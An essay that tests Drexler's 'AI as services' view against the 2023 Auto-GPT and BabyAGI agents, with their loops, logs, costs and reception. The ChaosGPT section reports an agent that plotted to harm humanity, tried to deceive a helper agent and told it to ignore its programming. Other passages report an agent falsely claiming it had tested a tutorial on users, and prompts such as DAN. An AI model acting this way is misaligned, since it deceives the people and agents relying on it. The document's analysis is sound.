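# Auto-GPT and the language-model agents of 2023 as evidence on whether language models are services

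## The claim that language models are services

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI are open-source programs that appeared in the spring of 2023. Each placed a large language model, typically OpenAI's GPT-4, inside a loop of ordinary software that gave the model a lasting goal, kept notes on progress and called it repeatedly. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper on the values of such systems, describes the aim as an autonomous agent that generates goals, works through subtasks and prompts itself to take the next action. Most of these programs failed on long tasks.

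Auto-GPT's trouble in pursuing goals bears on an older dispute about what advanced AI would be like. For decades, many people who worried about AI pictured an agent, a single system with aims of its own that plans and acts over long periods. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, instead pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services. A service performs a bounded task on request and pursues no goal beyond it. If language models are services by nature, Auto-GPT's trouble is roughly what one would expect. Whether that inference holds depends on exactly what the services view claims.

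### One call to a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The initial text is called the prompt, and it can hold a question, a page of instructions, a document to summarise or the record of a whole conversation. A call is one prompt and the reply to it.

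The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, OpenAI adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it got better at predicting the next token in public and licensed text. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. On the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tried, the model did about as well on average before the second stage as after it, so most of its competence seems to have come from learning to predict text.

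A model's weights stay the same after release, however many people use it. OpenAI listed among GPT-4's limitations that it "does not learn from experience". Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless software stores it and sends it back. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless" and illustrates this with a knock-knock joke, which the model can continue only because the developer's program sends the earlier lines along with the new one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has developers send the full conversation history with each request by default. OpenAI will now keep the history on its own servers if a developer prefers, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input each time.

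The software can also send only a limited amount of text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting both the prompt and the reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the much larger body of text used in training. Each turn of a conversation adds to the total, and when the window is nearly full the software has to drop or summarise something. This was a practical constraint in 2023, when OpenAI named the limited window as another of GPT-4's weaknesses. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, from March 2026, describes a window of a million tokens. A program can resend much more text with a window that size, but it still has to resend the text with each request.

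The software around a model is called a scaffold. It writes the prompts, stores the notes, runs any commands in the model's replies and calls the model again. A model and a scaffold working together toward a goal make a language-model agent. *The Shadow Self* uses a common definition of "agent", an entity that perceives its environment and takes actions to achieve specific goals. A translation program comes close to meeting that definition, since it receives text and acts on it for a purpose. This dispute calls for a stricter definition, in which an agent keeps choosing actions toward a goal across many steps and adjusts when obstacles appear. By that standard, a single call to GPT-4 is not an agent, but GPT-4 in a loop, with its goal stored in the scaffold, might be.

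### The 2019 report

The services view is older than ChatGPT. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, collects documents that Drexler had been circulating since December 2016. The report appeared a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a distant ancestor of GPT-4, so the systems Drexler had in mind were translators, image recognisers, game players and self-driving cars. He was arguing against the assumption, central to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that a very capable AI would be a rational agent pursuing goals in the world.

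Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client". The client may be a person or another program, and big services use smaller ones, as a self-driving car uses separate systems for vision and planning. But an autonomous system might use its intelligence in ways that serve no outside client, and Drexler writes that it then makes more sense to talk about goals than about services.

Drexler answers the objection that a collection of narrow tools does not add up to general intelligence by starting from what people want AI to do, such as drive a car, prove a theorem or design a spacecraft. No single task of this kind requires every ability, but meeting all possible demands requires a general capacity to produce new abilities when someone needs them. Producing a new ability is itself a task, with stages such as design, training, testing and upgrading, and AI researchers were already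 automating parts of it. A collection of services that includes the service of developing new services could therefore in time cover everything that anyone hoped to get from a general-purpose mind. In this scheme, agents are "a class of service-providing products" that customers might well order, but progress in AI does not depend on them.

His favourite example is translation. The task is bounded because it ends once the text is translated. A better translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry, but that knowledge would give it no reason to do anything except translate. In *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about the report, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that handles multilingual puns with ease and is still a translation app.

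Two further arguments support the example. The first is that learning and performing are separate in machines in a way that they are not in people. Developers train a system, freeze it and release it, and the released version works without changing. The second is that hard optimisation for a bounded task narrows a machine, as Drexler points out, though writers on AI risk had tended to treat optimisation as a source of danger. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, and a translation system under pressure to be both good and inexpensive to run will use no computation on anything but translation. He adds that the task must be limited in space, time and scope, and that the measure of success must penalise resource use and side effects.

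Those conditions are the most vulnerable part of the argument. Translation is an easy case because the job ends once the output is produced. Running a business has no natural end, and neither does a loosely worded instruction to make money. Drexler thinks that large projects break down into bounded pieces, with people choosing among plans along the way, and much human work looks like that. But he also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that combinations of services might begin to behave like agents without anyone intending it, and that people may well build open-ended agents on purpose. He gives money-maximisers as an example of a particularly hard problem.

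The report both describes AI development and recommends a direction for it. Drexler thought that AI development was already producing services and that developers should keep to that pattern because it was safer. If most developers built other kinds of systems instead, the description would be wrong, but the recommendation could still be sound.

### The version for language models

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general model could translate, summarise, write code and hold a conversation, depending on the prompt. The technology surprised him, but he thought his framework still held because a general model can fill a narrow role.

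Drexler wrote in *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023) that language models "are not agents that seek goals" but generators of varied outputs, most of which people throw away. He contrasted two ways of using such models. In a unitary agent, one opaque system contains the goals, plans and actions. In what he called an open agency, a prompt sets the goal, several models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose with the help of those criticisms, and task-focused systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps under a budget and a schedule. The same powerful model could fill every one of these roles. Separating the jobs and being able to stop and revise between steps keep the arrangement in check.

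Drexler's *Role Architectures*, dated 30 March 2023, the same spring that Auto-GPT appeared, gives the fullest argument that the models themselves lack goals. The argument is based on how pre-training works. If a training document contains the sentence "The patient died", training raises the probability that the model gives to "died" after "The patient", and if another document has "recovered" instead, training raises the probability of that word in the same way. The documents already exist, so no prediction can change what comes next in them, and the model is never rewarded for making one outcome happen rather than another. Training also doesn't favour easy text over hard text. Drexler concludes that the models "have no preference for different states of the world", and that language models have falsified the idea that intelligence must come with goals.

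The premise about training is right, but the conclusion goes a little further. Training that never rewards a preference might still produce one by accident, and human text is full of preferences for a model to pick up. Still, the absence of any pressure toward a goal is a good reason to doubt that the model has a strong one. A more serious limit is that Drexler's argument covers only base models, which are trained only to predict text. He noted this in a footnote and warned that reinforcement learning from human feedback could create "strong (and potentially perverse) intrinsic preferences". OpenAI had trained the released version of GPT-4 this way, so the model that programmers put into loops in 2023 was already outside the most secure part of the argument.

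Drexler also wrote that a model without goals of its own can act as though it had them. Language models learn from text about people and from fiction about machines, and they can play almost any character in it, "effectively becoming agents themselves". The character might be helpful, but it might also be deceptive and power-seeking, since the training text includes many stories in which an AI tries to take over the world. He pointed to Sydney, the persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing search, and to DAN, a prompt that got ChatGPT to drop its restraints. He concluded that language models are close to the best case for safety in having strong abilities without built-in goals, and the worst case in how easily a prompt can draw dangerous goals out of them.

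On this account, such a model stays bounded mostly because of how people use it. Each call starts from the same fixed weights with no memory of the last. Even a request for a ten-year plan is a short task, because the model writes the plan and stops. *Role Architectures* acknowledges that stored memory weakens this protection. Some jobs need it, and Drexler thought it acceptable in a focused setting, for example when an engineering system adds designs to a shared library. He wanted the stored material to be readable so that people could audit it. He also noted that open-source tools for combining language models with memory and other software were already multiplying. In another footnote, he imagines with heavy irony a world in which companies let models read their own earlier outputs from the web and automate the prompting, which comes close to describing Auto-GPT.

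In July 2023, when the first wave of agents was a few months old, Drexler reviewed the 2019 report section by section. He judged that its general model still fitted the facts well and that the world so far looked like one of AI services. But he conceded that language models suggested general agentic systems were "more directly accessible than previously thought". He had argued in 2019 that an all-purpose agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, and he now granted that a single model with such broad abilities had weakened that argument considerably, but had not defeated it. He also thought people would probably build general agents even though services had made them less valuable, and the 2019 report had already predicted that such agents would come unless someone actively prevented them. He added that he had never meant to dismiss the older worries about agents, only to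 widen the range of systems people considered.

Drexler has kept to this view since. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which had appeared by January 2026, treats the industry's "agentic" products as arrangements of task-focused behaviour. It accepts that models can represent goals and behave in goal-directed ways, but classes these as abilities that models have been trained to apply to tasks. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, credits Drexler with having seen before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services. That description fits ChatGPT's early uses but leaves open what happens once people start connecting the services.

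### Three claims and what would count against them

Drexler presents all of this as one connected outlook. It contains three claims that can be true or false independently, and evidence about Auto-GPT bears on each differently. Drexler does not divide or name the claims this way himself.

The model claim is that the trained model has no lasting goals of its own. The words "lasting" and "of its own" matter because everyone agrees that a model will work toward a goal in its prompt. A discussion in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, states the claim concisely, saying that language models do not seem to have preferences that are coherent over time unless a prompt or scaffold explicitly tries to supply them. An agent that tries to make money because its prompt tells it to is therefore no evidence against the claim. Counterevidence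 would have to show that a model's choices consistently favor the same outcome across many fresh calls, with different prompts, no stored notes and no instruction to pursue that outcome, even when this makes the model worse at its task. One odd reply would not be enough, since a model that can play any character will sometimes play a strange one.

The system claim is that people can build useful systems from such models and keep them to bounded tasks and roles. Because it concerns what is possible, a reckless program that runs out of control does not refute it. It would be refuted if competent builders limited a system's inputs, budget and permitted actions, and the system still regularly got around those limits to pursue something outside its assignment. It would also be refuted if the limits held only by making the system useless for the work people need, because that work requires long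 memory and wide freedom to act. The system claim can be true even if the model claim is false. Drexler designed his role architectures for poorly aligned models, meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend, and relied on separate critics and small steps to catch the errors.

The demand claim is that general agents offer little that services do not, so there is no compelling reason to build them. Drexler's 2019 argument is about self-modifying agents with open-ended goals, and he counts a stable agent with a limited job as a service. If every useful agent is then classed as a service, no evidence could count against the claim. A fair test has to define both sides of the comparison beforehand. The general agent takes a broad goal and decides for itself how to pursue it over many steps, while the alternative is a set of bounded services with people making the choices between them.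 The claim is weakened if people who have both available keep paying for the agent, and if it does work that the services cannot match at similar cost and quality.

The mere fact that someone built a general agent would show much less, because Drexler expected curiosity and old ambitions to produce such agents even where they had no practical advantage. In *Role Architectures* he added bragging rights to these motives. Microsoft researchers had provided an example that same week by suggesting giving language models "agency and intrinsic motivation" as a direction for future work.

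## How Auto-GPT and BabyAGI gave a model a lasting goal

Toran Richards, a programmer who publishes as Significant Gravitas, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, and the investor Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI on 2 April. Neither trained a model, so only the scaffold around the model was new. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a newsletter article for AI engineers, describes both programs as existing models run in an infinite loop, with prompts for reasoning and for choosing tools.

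Both projects grew out of the idea of a business that runs itself. In his first demonstration, Richards gave Auto-GPT the role of an AI that develops and runs businesses to increase its user's net worth. Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder", and he told Fortune (2023) that he had hoped to create a company run entirely by GPT-4. He realised that his prototype would work better as an agent for general tasks only after a friend had named it BabyAGI. Both men therefore began with an open-ended job, which does not fit Drexler's idea of a bounded service well.

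### One cycle of Auto-GPT

To start an Auto-GPT run, the user types a name for the agent, a description of its role and up to five goals. In *Auto-GPT*, Corin (2023) created an agent called Finance-GPT to help allocate an investment portfolio. Its goals were to identify securities to buy, draw up a list of trades, and keep evaluating and adjusting the portfolio. The program saves the name, role and goals in a small text file. When the user next starts Auto-GPT, it reads the file and offers to continue as Finance-GPT.

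The scaffold turns the file into the opening of a prompt. The opening tells the model that it is Finance-GPT, states its role, instructs it to make decisions without asking the user for help, and lists its goals by number. The text after the goals is the same for every user, except that the scaffold leaves out shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer's operating system, if the user has not allowed them. This text tells the model that its short-term memory is limited and that it should save important information to files. It lists about twenty commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing a file, running a Python program, doing nothing, and shutting down because the task is complete. One command starts a second agent on the cheaper GPT-3.5 to do a simple job. The prompt also tells the model to criticise its own behaviour constantly and to finish in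 as few steps as possible.

The scaffold put this opening into every call and added other material after it. In the version from mid-April 2023, the prompt and the reply together were limited to 4,000 tokens by default, and the scaffold kept at least 1,000 of those free for the reply. After the opening came the date and time, then the ten stored notes from earlier in the run that were closest in meaning to the last nine messages. The scaffold measured closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from each text so that similar texts get similar numbers. If the opening and the notes came to more than 2,500 tokens, the scaffold dropped notes until they fitted. It then added recent messages, newest first, until it ran out of space. The goals therefore stayed in the prompt throughout a run, even though early search results could drop out.

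The prompt ends with a request for the model to determine which command to use next. According to a comment in the code, the programmers put this request last because the notes and messages before it could distract the model from its immediate task of picking a command.

The model replies in JSON, a text format that other software can read easily. One part, labelled "thoughts", contains the main idea, the reasoning behind it, a bulleted plan, a line of self-criticism and a summary for the user. The other part contains the name of a single command and its details, such as the words to search for. The command comes last, so it depends on the plan and criticism the model has just written.

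In 2022, before Richards built Auto-GPT, Shunyu Yao and colleagues had introduced this pattern under the name ReAct. ReAct prompts a model to alternate written reasoning with actions and to read the result of each action before reasoning again. Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, points out that Auto-GPT follows the same sequence with extra steps for reasoning and criticism. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, written for the venture capital firm Sequoia, Chen looks through the code and likewise calls Auto-GPT a modified ReAct loop and "a light prompting layer".

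When the reply arrives, the scaffold repairs any formatting mistakes in the JSON and shows the user the model's thoughts and proposed command. By default, it then waits for the user's input. The README, or user guide, for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* lists the options: "y" approves the command, "y -5" approves the next five commands, and "n" ends the run. The scaffold treats anything else as feedback, so it skips the proposed command and passes the user's comment to the model in the next prompt.

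In continuous mode, the scaffold instead runs every command without the user's approval. The README advises against this mode and warns that the program may run forever or take actions the user would not normally authorise. A user can set a maximum number of cycles beforehand or interrupt the program from the keyboard.

After running a command, the scaffold added the result, such as a page of search results or an error message, to the message history. It also saved the model's reply, the result and any feedback in a note it could retrieve later, then built the next prompt. Auto-GPT wiped these notes at startup unless the user had chosen one particular database and changed a setting, so they usually didn't carry over to the next run. The goals stayed in their file, so an agent restarted the next day could have the same goals but no record of what it had done about them.

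### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI is much smaller. Its April 2023 README, which the GitHub user papiguy copied in *babyagi*, counts 140 lines in the script, of which 105 are code. Auto-GPT had about 7,300 lines by Latent Space's count. BabyAGI's user supplies an objective and, optionally, a first task. The script keeps a to-do list and repeats one cycle, in which MODEL stands for a call to the language model:

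```
tasks = [first task]

repeat forever:
    task    = take the first item off tasks
    notes   = look up related earlier results
    result  = MODEL(objective, notes, task)            # execute
    save result
    tasks  += MODEL(objective, task, result, tasks)    # create
    tasks   = MODEL(objective, tasks)                  # reorder
```

In each cycle, the script makes three separate calls to the model and includes the objective in all of them. The model carries out one task in the first call, uses the result to propose further tasks in the second, and puts the task list in a sensible order in the third. The README calls these functions the execution agent, the task creation agent and the prioritization agent, but all three are the same model with different prompts. LangChain, a library for building on language models, includes its own version of BabyAGI, which also passes the objective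 along whenever it executes a task or creates new ones.

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI keep their plans in different places. In Auto-GPT, the model writes a new plan of a few bullet points in each reply, and an old plan lasts only while the scaffold has room for that reply in the prompt. BabyAGI's plan is a task list in the script's own memory. The script always takes the first task, so the model can influence which task comes next only by adding tasks or changing their order.

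The original BabyAGI also had no tools, so "executing" a task meant writing text about it. If the objective is to start a company and the first task is to interview ten customers, the model can write interview questions or an imaginary summary of what the customers said, but it can't contact anyone. BabyAGI stores whatever the model writes as the result, and the creation call then produces follow-up tasks based on it. In an example in LangChain's documentation, BabyAGI without tools makes a list of tasks but gets no concrete results from them.

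The original BabyAGI also had no approval step or rule for stopping. Finishing one task can add several new ones, so the list may never run out. LangChain's version stops when the list is empty or after a maximum number of rounds.

### A run that began well

A user called _scott published the complete log of an Auto-GPT run on the website of Weights & Biases, a company whose software records what AI programs do. Judging by the forecasts in the agent's search results, the run took place around 10 April 2023. The user named the agent Weather-Master and gave it four goals: find the current weather in Dublin, find it in San Francisco, calculate the difference, and shut down. The task has a definite end and would take a person a minute or two, so it is a much easier test than running a business.

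In its first reply, the model wrote a plan that followed the goals closely and issued a command to search Google for the current weather in Dublin. The search returned eight results, several of which already gave a temperature. In its second reply, the model picked the AccuWeather page and gave the scaffold a question to answer from it. The scaffold fetched the page and reported 12°C and mostly cloudy. In its third and fourth replies, the model did the same for San Francisco, where it was 9°C. Each time, the model dropped the finished items from its plan.

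After four calls, the model only had to subtract 9 from 12 and stop. The run began to stray with the fifth reply, in which the model wrote a four-line Python program to do the subtraction and sent it with a command named "evaluate_code". This command reviews a program and proposes improvements, though its name suggests that it runs the program and reports the answer. The review recommended more descriptive variable names and some comments.

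In its sixth reply, the model renamed "dublin_temp" to "dublin_temperature", submitted the program for review again, and got the same two suggestions. The seventh reply added comments but contained a formatting mistake, so the scaffold returned an error. The eighth corrected the mistake and got three suggestions, one of which was to add comments. When the ninth reply proposed another review, the user told the agent that the code looked fine and to run it. The model answered that it would run the code, but chose "evaluate_code" again. The user repeated the instruction two calls later with the same result, and the log ends at the twelfth reply.

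None of the twelve replies contains the answer, three degrees. The list of commands included one for running a Python file, but the model never used it. The line for self-criticism reads "None" in every reply. Auto-GPT's programmers later renamed the command "analyze_code", which suggests that the old name had misled the model in other runs too.

All four of the agent's goals were at the top of every prompt, and every plan from the fifth reply onward still mentions calculating the difference, or running the code to do so, and then shutting down. But the agent's actions now followed the reviewer's suggestions, which were the latest thing in the prompt, instead of that plan.

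Corin's Finance-GPT went off course even sooner. It searched for the state of the financial market, then for the best-performing stocks and funds, and opened a Forbes article. It then repeatedly tried to download that article, even after Corin told it to look for mutual funds. When Corin started again with the same goals, the agent produced a sensible five-point plan and then chose the "do nothing" command. Two logs that users chose to publish are not enough to tell how often agents got stuck, but it could happen on a bounded task as well as an open-ended one.

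### What a run cost

With each call, the user pays again for the model to read the goals, the list of commands and the recent history. OpenAI's price for GPT-4 in spring 2023 was $0.03 per thousand tokens of input and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output. The standard version had a context window of about 8,000 tokens. A call that filled nearly all of it, with 6,400 tokens in and 1,600 out, cost:

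| | Tokens | Price per thousand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6,400 | $0.03 | $0.192 |
| Output | 1,600 | $0.06 | $0.096 |
| One call | 8,000 | | $0.288 |
| Fifty calls | 400,000 | | $14.40 |

Two thirds of the money goes on input, much of which the model has already processed in an earlier call. The total leaves out the smaller calls that some commands make, such as those to summarise a web page.

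Auto-GPT limited each call to 4,000 tokens, which made a run cheaper than this. A GPT-4 call with 3,000 tokens in and 1,000 out cost $0.15, so fifty calls cost $7.50. The weather run would have cost $1.80, including $1.20 for the eight calls in which the program failed to do a subtraction. The true figure was probably lower, since the replies were short. Significant Gravitas still called the program "quite expensive to run" and told users to set a spending limit with OpenAI. BabyAGI needed three calls for every task, but its default model was GPT-3.5, which cost only $0.002 per thousand tokens.

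In mid-April, Auto-GPT's code sent the calls in its main loop to whichever model the settings listed as "fast", which a comment in the code identifies as GPT-3.5. At GPT-3.5's price, fifty calls of 4,000 tokens cost 40 cents. The README described Auto-GPT as driven by GPT-4, so some users who thought they were watching GPT-4 fail were probably watching a weaker model. The weather log doesn't include the model's name, so it illustrates well how the loop worked but is poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do.

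### Where the goal was

Weather-Master's goals were four lines of text that the scaffold sent to the model with every call. The model's weights did not change from the first call to the twelfth, and between calls the model did no work on the weather in Dublin. Only the scaffold stored the goals and the record of what had happened so far.

A user could therefore change the goal without changing the model. Someone who stopped Finance-GPT, typed new goals into its file and restarted it would have an agent with different aims and the same weights. A user could also keep the goal and change the model. BabyAGI's README explains how to replace OpenAI's model with Meta's Llama by changing a setting. The script would then continue, giving the new model the old objective.

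_scott also tried a run in which the only goal was to chat in a friendly way until told to stop. In its first reply, the model noted that the user had given no specific task, and it chose the command to do nothing. It chose the same command in the next three calls, while writing pleasant remarks about the user's walk. The model did not make up a task when the prompt gave none, as the model claim would predict, but four calls are very little evidence, and the prompt had offered doing nothing as an option.

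The model's weights did not change while Auto-GPT ran, so running it did not put a goal into the model. The model could still have had goals that it picked up in training, since those would have been in the weights from the first call to the last.

The model in this arrangement can be described as a service that a program calls many times. In each call, the model completes a bounded task and stops. It reads some text and proposes a command or, in BabyAGI's case, writes a result or reorders a list. This description is accurate about the mechanism. An observer can use it to find the goal, which is in a readable file, and to end the pursuit of that goal by stopping the calls.

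BabyAGI fits this description especially well because its script gives the model separate jobs, much as Drexler recommended. But it left out the human choices, the budget and the schedule that were meant to constrain his open agency.

The model and scaffold can also be described as one agent, which fits how they behaved. Weather-Master decided to search Google and consult AccuWeather's page without the user asking for either, took those steps in a sensible order and updated its plan after each result. It was much worse at dealing with obstacles. It responded to the reviewer's comments and the formatting error, but its adjustments brought it no closer to the answer.

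The failure is also easier to see at this level. Tidying up a program after a reviewer asks for clearer names is reasonable in a single call. It becomes a failure only when it is repeated call after call, so someone who judged each reply separately as a piece of service could miss it. The system claim also has to be tested on the model and scaffold together, because both are involved in spending the money and deleting the files.

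Auto-GPT's approval setting partly determines which description is more useful. With approval switched on, a person sees each proposed command and decides whether to allow another call, so Auto-GPT works much like a service with an unusually persistent client. In continuous mode, the loop runs without approval, and the only human instruction still in force is the goal the user typed at the start.

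## How the agents were received in 2023

Few people noticed Auto-GPT at first. A first version, named EntrepreneurGPT, dates to 16 March 2023, according to Know Your Meme, a website that records internet trends, and Auto-GPT was released on 30 March. Interest surged after 2 April, when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tweeted that "AutoGPTs" were the next frontier of prompt engineering. He compared one call to GPT with one instruction on a computer and pointed out that programmers could string calls together into programs. The next day Auto-GPT was the top trending project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

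GitHub users mark projects they like with a star. Know Your Meme counted about 33,000 stars for Auto-GPT on 12 April. According to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, Auto-GPT passed 100,000 nine days later, which was more stars than the programming language Go had, while BabyAGI had 12,000. *AutoGPT*, a company profile by AI Engineer, lists about 186,900 for August 2026, so more than half of the stars came in the first few weeks. But people can give a star with one click, without installing the program or finishing a task with it. One user wrote that they watched Auto-GPT for hours like a television show and enjoyed the moments when it went wrong.

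Installing Auto-GPT took some patience with Python, and other developers soon offered versions that ran in a web browser. New Atlas' *The insane promise* recommended two of them, AgentGPT and Aomni, and mentioned a forthcoming third, Do Anything Machine, which its makers advertised as "a to-do list that does itself for you". Others modified BabyAGI so that it could act on the internet, which Nakajima's original could not do. By mid-April, when Fortune published Kahn's (2023) *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, "AutoGPT" had become a name for the whole category of agents.

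Kahn thought these free programs might threaten well-funded start-ups trying to sell AI assistants, such as Adept AI, which had raised $415 million, and Inflection AI, which had raised $225 million. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told him there was "definitely an exciting opportunity here". Benaich also said it remained to be seen what the agents were best suited for and how robust they would be once the public gave them all sorts of unusual tasks. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, found it easy to imagine agents that would be hard to control. The most immediate risk he saw was accidentally running up a large bill with OpenAI.

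### What users got out of them

Most of the success stories involved research on the web. Search Engine Journal reproduced a post from 9 April in which a developer named Sully Omar shared the result of using an agent to research the market for waterproof shoes. The agent had written a report on the top five companies, with their pros and cons, in eight minutes for ten cents. Kahn found people using agents to look for sales leads, research new products, prepare for podcasts, and write and test software.

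*Why I Fired My AI Agent*, an article in the magazine The New Atlantis, describes how its writer had an agent look for a restaurant. Google searches for French restaurants turned up nothing suitable, so the program rewrote its search code to use a different search engine, ran it again and eventually met the goal. Weather-Master never managed to adjust to an obstacle in this way. Auto-GPT could evidently behave as an agent in the strict sense some of the time.

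In mid-April, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, asked in *On AutoGPT* what the program had accomplished. He answered "Nothing, absolutely nothing", then conceded that this was not quite fair. Some users found it good at market research, and faster than putting the questions to GPT-4 or Bing themselves. But the positive reports seemed limited to things GPT-4 or Bing could do anyway, with the loop saving the user some prompting. Otherwise he found agents that got distracted, went in circles and left work half-finished, and a "surprising amount of dead silence" from people who would normally have been boasting. The silence is weak evidence, since the program was two weeks old and Mowshowitz allowed that most users were still setting it up, but it does suggest that the excitement came from what people expected of the agents.

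Enthusiasts described the same faults. Omar told Fast Company Middle East that the agents "get confused" and cannot tell that they have already done something and are going in a loop. Sequoia Capital's staff tried agents on email digests and travel plans, and observed that an agent could break a job into sensible steps and then fail to carry them out. It might repeat one step indefinitely, or imagine that it had completed a step and get stuck because nothing outside the loop corrected it. Karpathy pointed to the finite context window as a reason that an agent could "go off the rails". (Three years later, Fortune (2026) reported, he had an agent running the lights, heating and security of his own house.)

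Runs that finished quickly were cheap, which is consistent with Omar's ten cents. The complaints about cost fit runs that did not finish, because an agent stuck in a loop kept making paid calls to OpenAI until someone stopped it.

Avram Piltch tested both programs for Tom's Hardware and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". In his best session, Auto-GPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to produce a working three-page website for an invented web design company. But the privacy policy listed personal information the company might collect, including names and addresses, even though Piltch had specified that it did not collect or sell user data. The home page also included praise for a nonexistent team of experienced developers.

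In another session, Auto-GPT drafted a Windows tutorial and proposed testing it on a sample group of users. Piltch approved the step out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the program reported that it had refined the tutorial based on their feedback, though it had no means of contacting anyone and the text had barely changed. Piltch also asked BabyAGI for five Windows tutorials, but it kept writing the first one and then replacing the whole list, so it never reached the second. These were bounded tasks with a clear finished product, so overly ambitious requests cannot explain all of the agents' failures.

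Piltch suggested that such agents might be "too autonomous to be useful", because they did not ask follow-up questions or let the user correct them midway. The complaint about correction applies better to BabyAGI than to Auto-GPT, which by default stopped before each command and accepted written comments. Piltch was right that Auto-GPT asked no questions, but a human designer was responsible for at least part of this excess autonomy, having written a prompt instructing the model to make decisions without the user's help. But removing that instruction might not have helped much, since Piltch had never seen an ordinary chatbot ask follow-up questions either.

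TechTarget's *Autonomous AI agents*, a later progress report for business readers, cited Adnan Masood, an AI architect at the consultancy UST, who said that some of the initial excitement was subsiding while interest in copilots grew. Copilots help with a piece of work while a person stays in charge. Masood still expected autonomous agents to be the future. Businesses were waiting to see how the new products would handle data security, auditing and human oversight.

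These accounts are anecdotal. People chose which runs to post, and Chen called the demonstrations "cherry-picked". Piltch tried only a handful of tasks, and some users were running GPT-3.5. The accounts are consistent enough to establish that agents often failed and how they failed, but measuring the failure rate required benchmarks, and the agents did badly on those too.

### ChaosGPT

The best-known run was that of ChaosGPT, an agent that an Auto-GPT user set up in early April and showed in a YouTube video. The press did not report the user's name. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the user gave the agent goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and ran it in continuous mode, so it needed no approval for its commands.

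ChaosGPT first set out to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Its Google search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, and it decided to tweet about the bomb to attract like-minded followers. It then started a helper agent on GPT-3.5 to research weapons further, but the helper replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google itself. At the time of Vice's report, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One of them called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence".

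According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the agent was a modified Auto-GPT that ran on GPT-3.5. If so, the agent that plotted and the helper that refused to join it used the same kind of model and differed mainly in their prompts. Drexler had written a week earlier that a language model can play almost any character, including a power-seeking one. ChaosGPT crudely illustrates this, but it is no evidence that GPT-3.5 had destructive goals of its own, because the user had typed them in. The plan to deceive the helper deserves a little more attention because the model came up with it in pursuit of the goal, although the user's list of goals had also mentioned controlling humanity through manipulation.

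Many people found the video funny, but a user who shared it on Auto-GPT's Discord chat server wrote "This is not funny". Writers on AI safety had often been asked why an AI would want to destroy humanity. Mowshowitz thought part of the answer, as ChaosGPT showed, was that people would tell it to. He considered Auto-GPT harmless for the time being and was glad, on balance, that people were building agents while they were still weak. But he worried about how quickly someone had chosen the worst instruction available, and that a more capable model would receive the same one. Some people on AI safety forums welcomed the stunt because the model was too weak to succeed and the attempt might alarm the public. Chen thought the popularity of agents had probably done more to spread fear of superintelligence than to hasten its arrival.

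ChaosGPT does little to test the system claim, because its user was not trying to keep it to a bounded task. The run continued after the helper refused. Other people were protected because the agent was not very capable and could do little more than search and tweet.

### From a general agent to blocks

Investors stayed interested after the first excitement faded. In 2023 a company formed around the project, hired most of the people who maintained the code, and raised a reported $12 million. Redpoint's *AutoGPT* lists the venture capital firm's seed investment in the company, which had dropped the hyphen from the project's name. The company had not yet given up on building a general agent. In AI Engineer's *The Future of Work* (2023), a talk at an engineering conference, Richards and two colleagues described their goal as an open-source generalist agent.

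The product that followed, the AutoGPT Platform, was rather different. Richards (2024), in *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*, defined an agent as "essentially an automated workflow that you design", which need not involve AI. A user builds one by connecting blocks on a screen, and "each block performs a single action" (project README, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *autogpt*). One block might fetch posts from Reddit, another might pass them to a language model for a summary, and a third might check a condition and route the result accordingly. The original loop remained available as AutoGPT Classic.

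In Auto-GPT, the model had decided what to do next after every step, whereas on the new platform the user decided in advance and the language model did the job assigned to its block. Richards promised that this arrangement would bring "reliable and predictable task execution". Two months later AutoGPT's *Introducing Agent Blocks* (2024) described the original program as "ultimately limited by the need to be a generalist". The post proposed teams of specialised agents instead, such as a sales system in which one agent collects prospects, a second finds their email addresses, a third writes personal messages and a fourth saves them as drafts.

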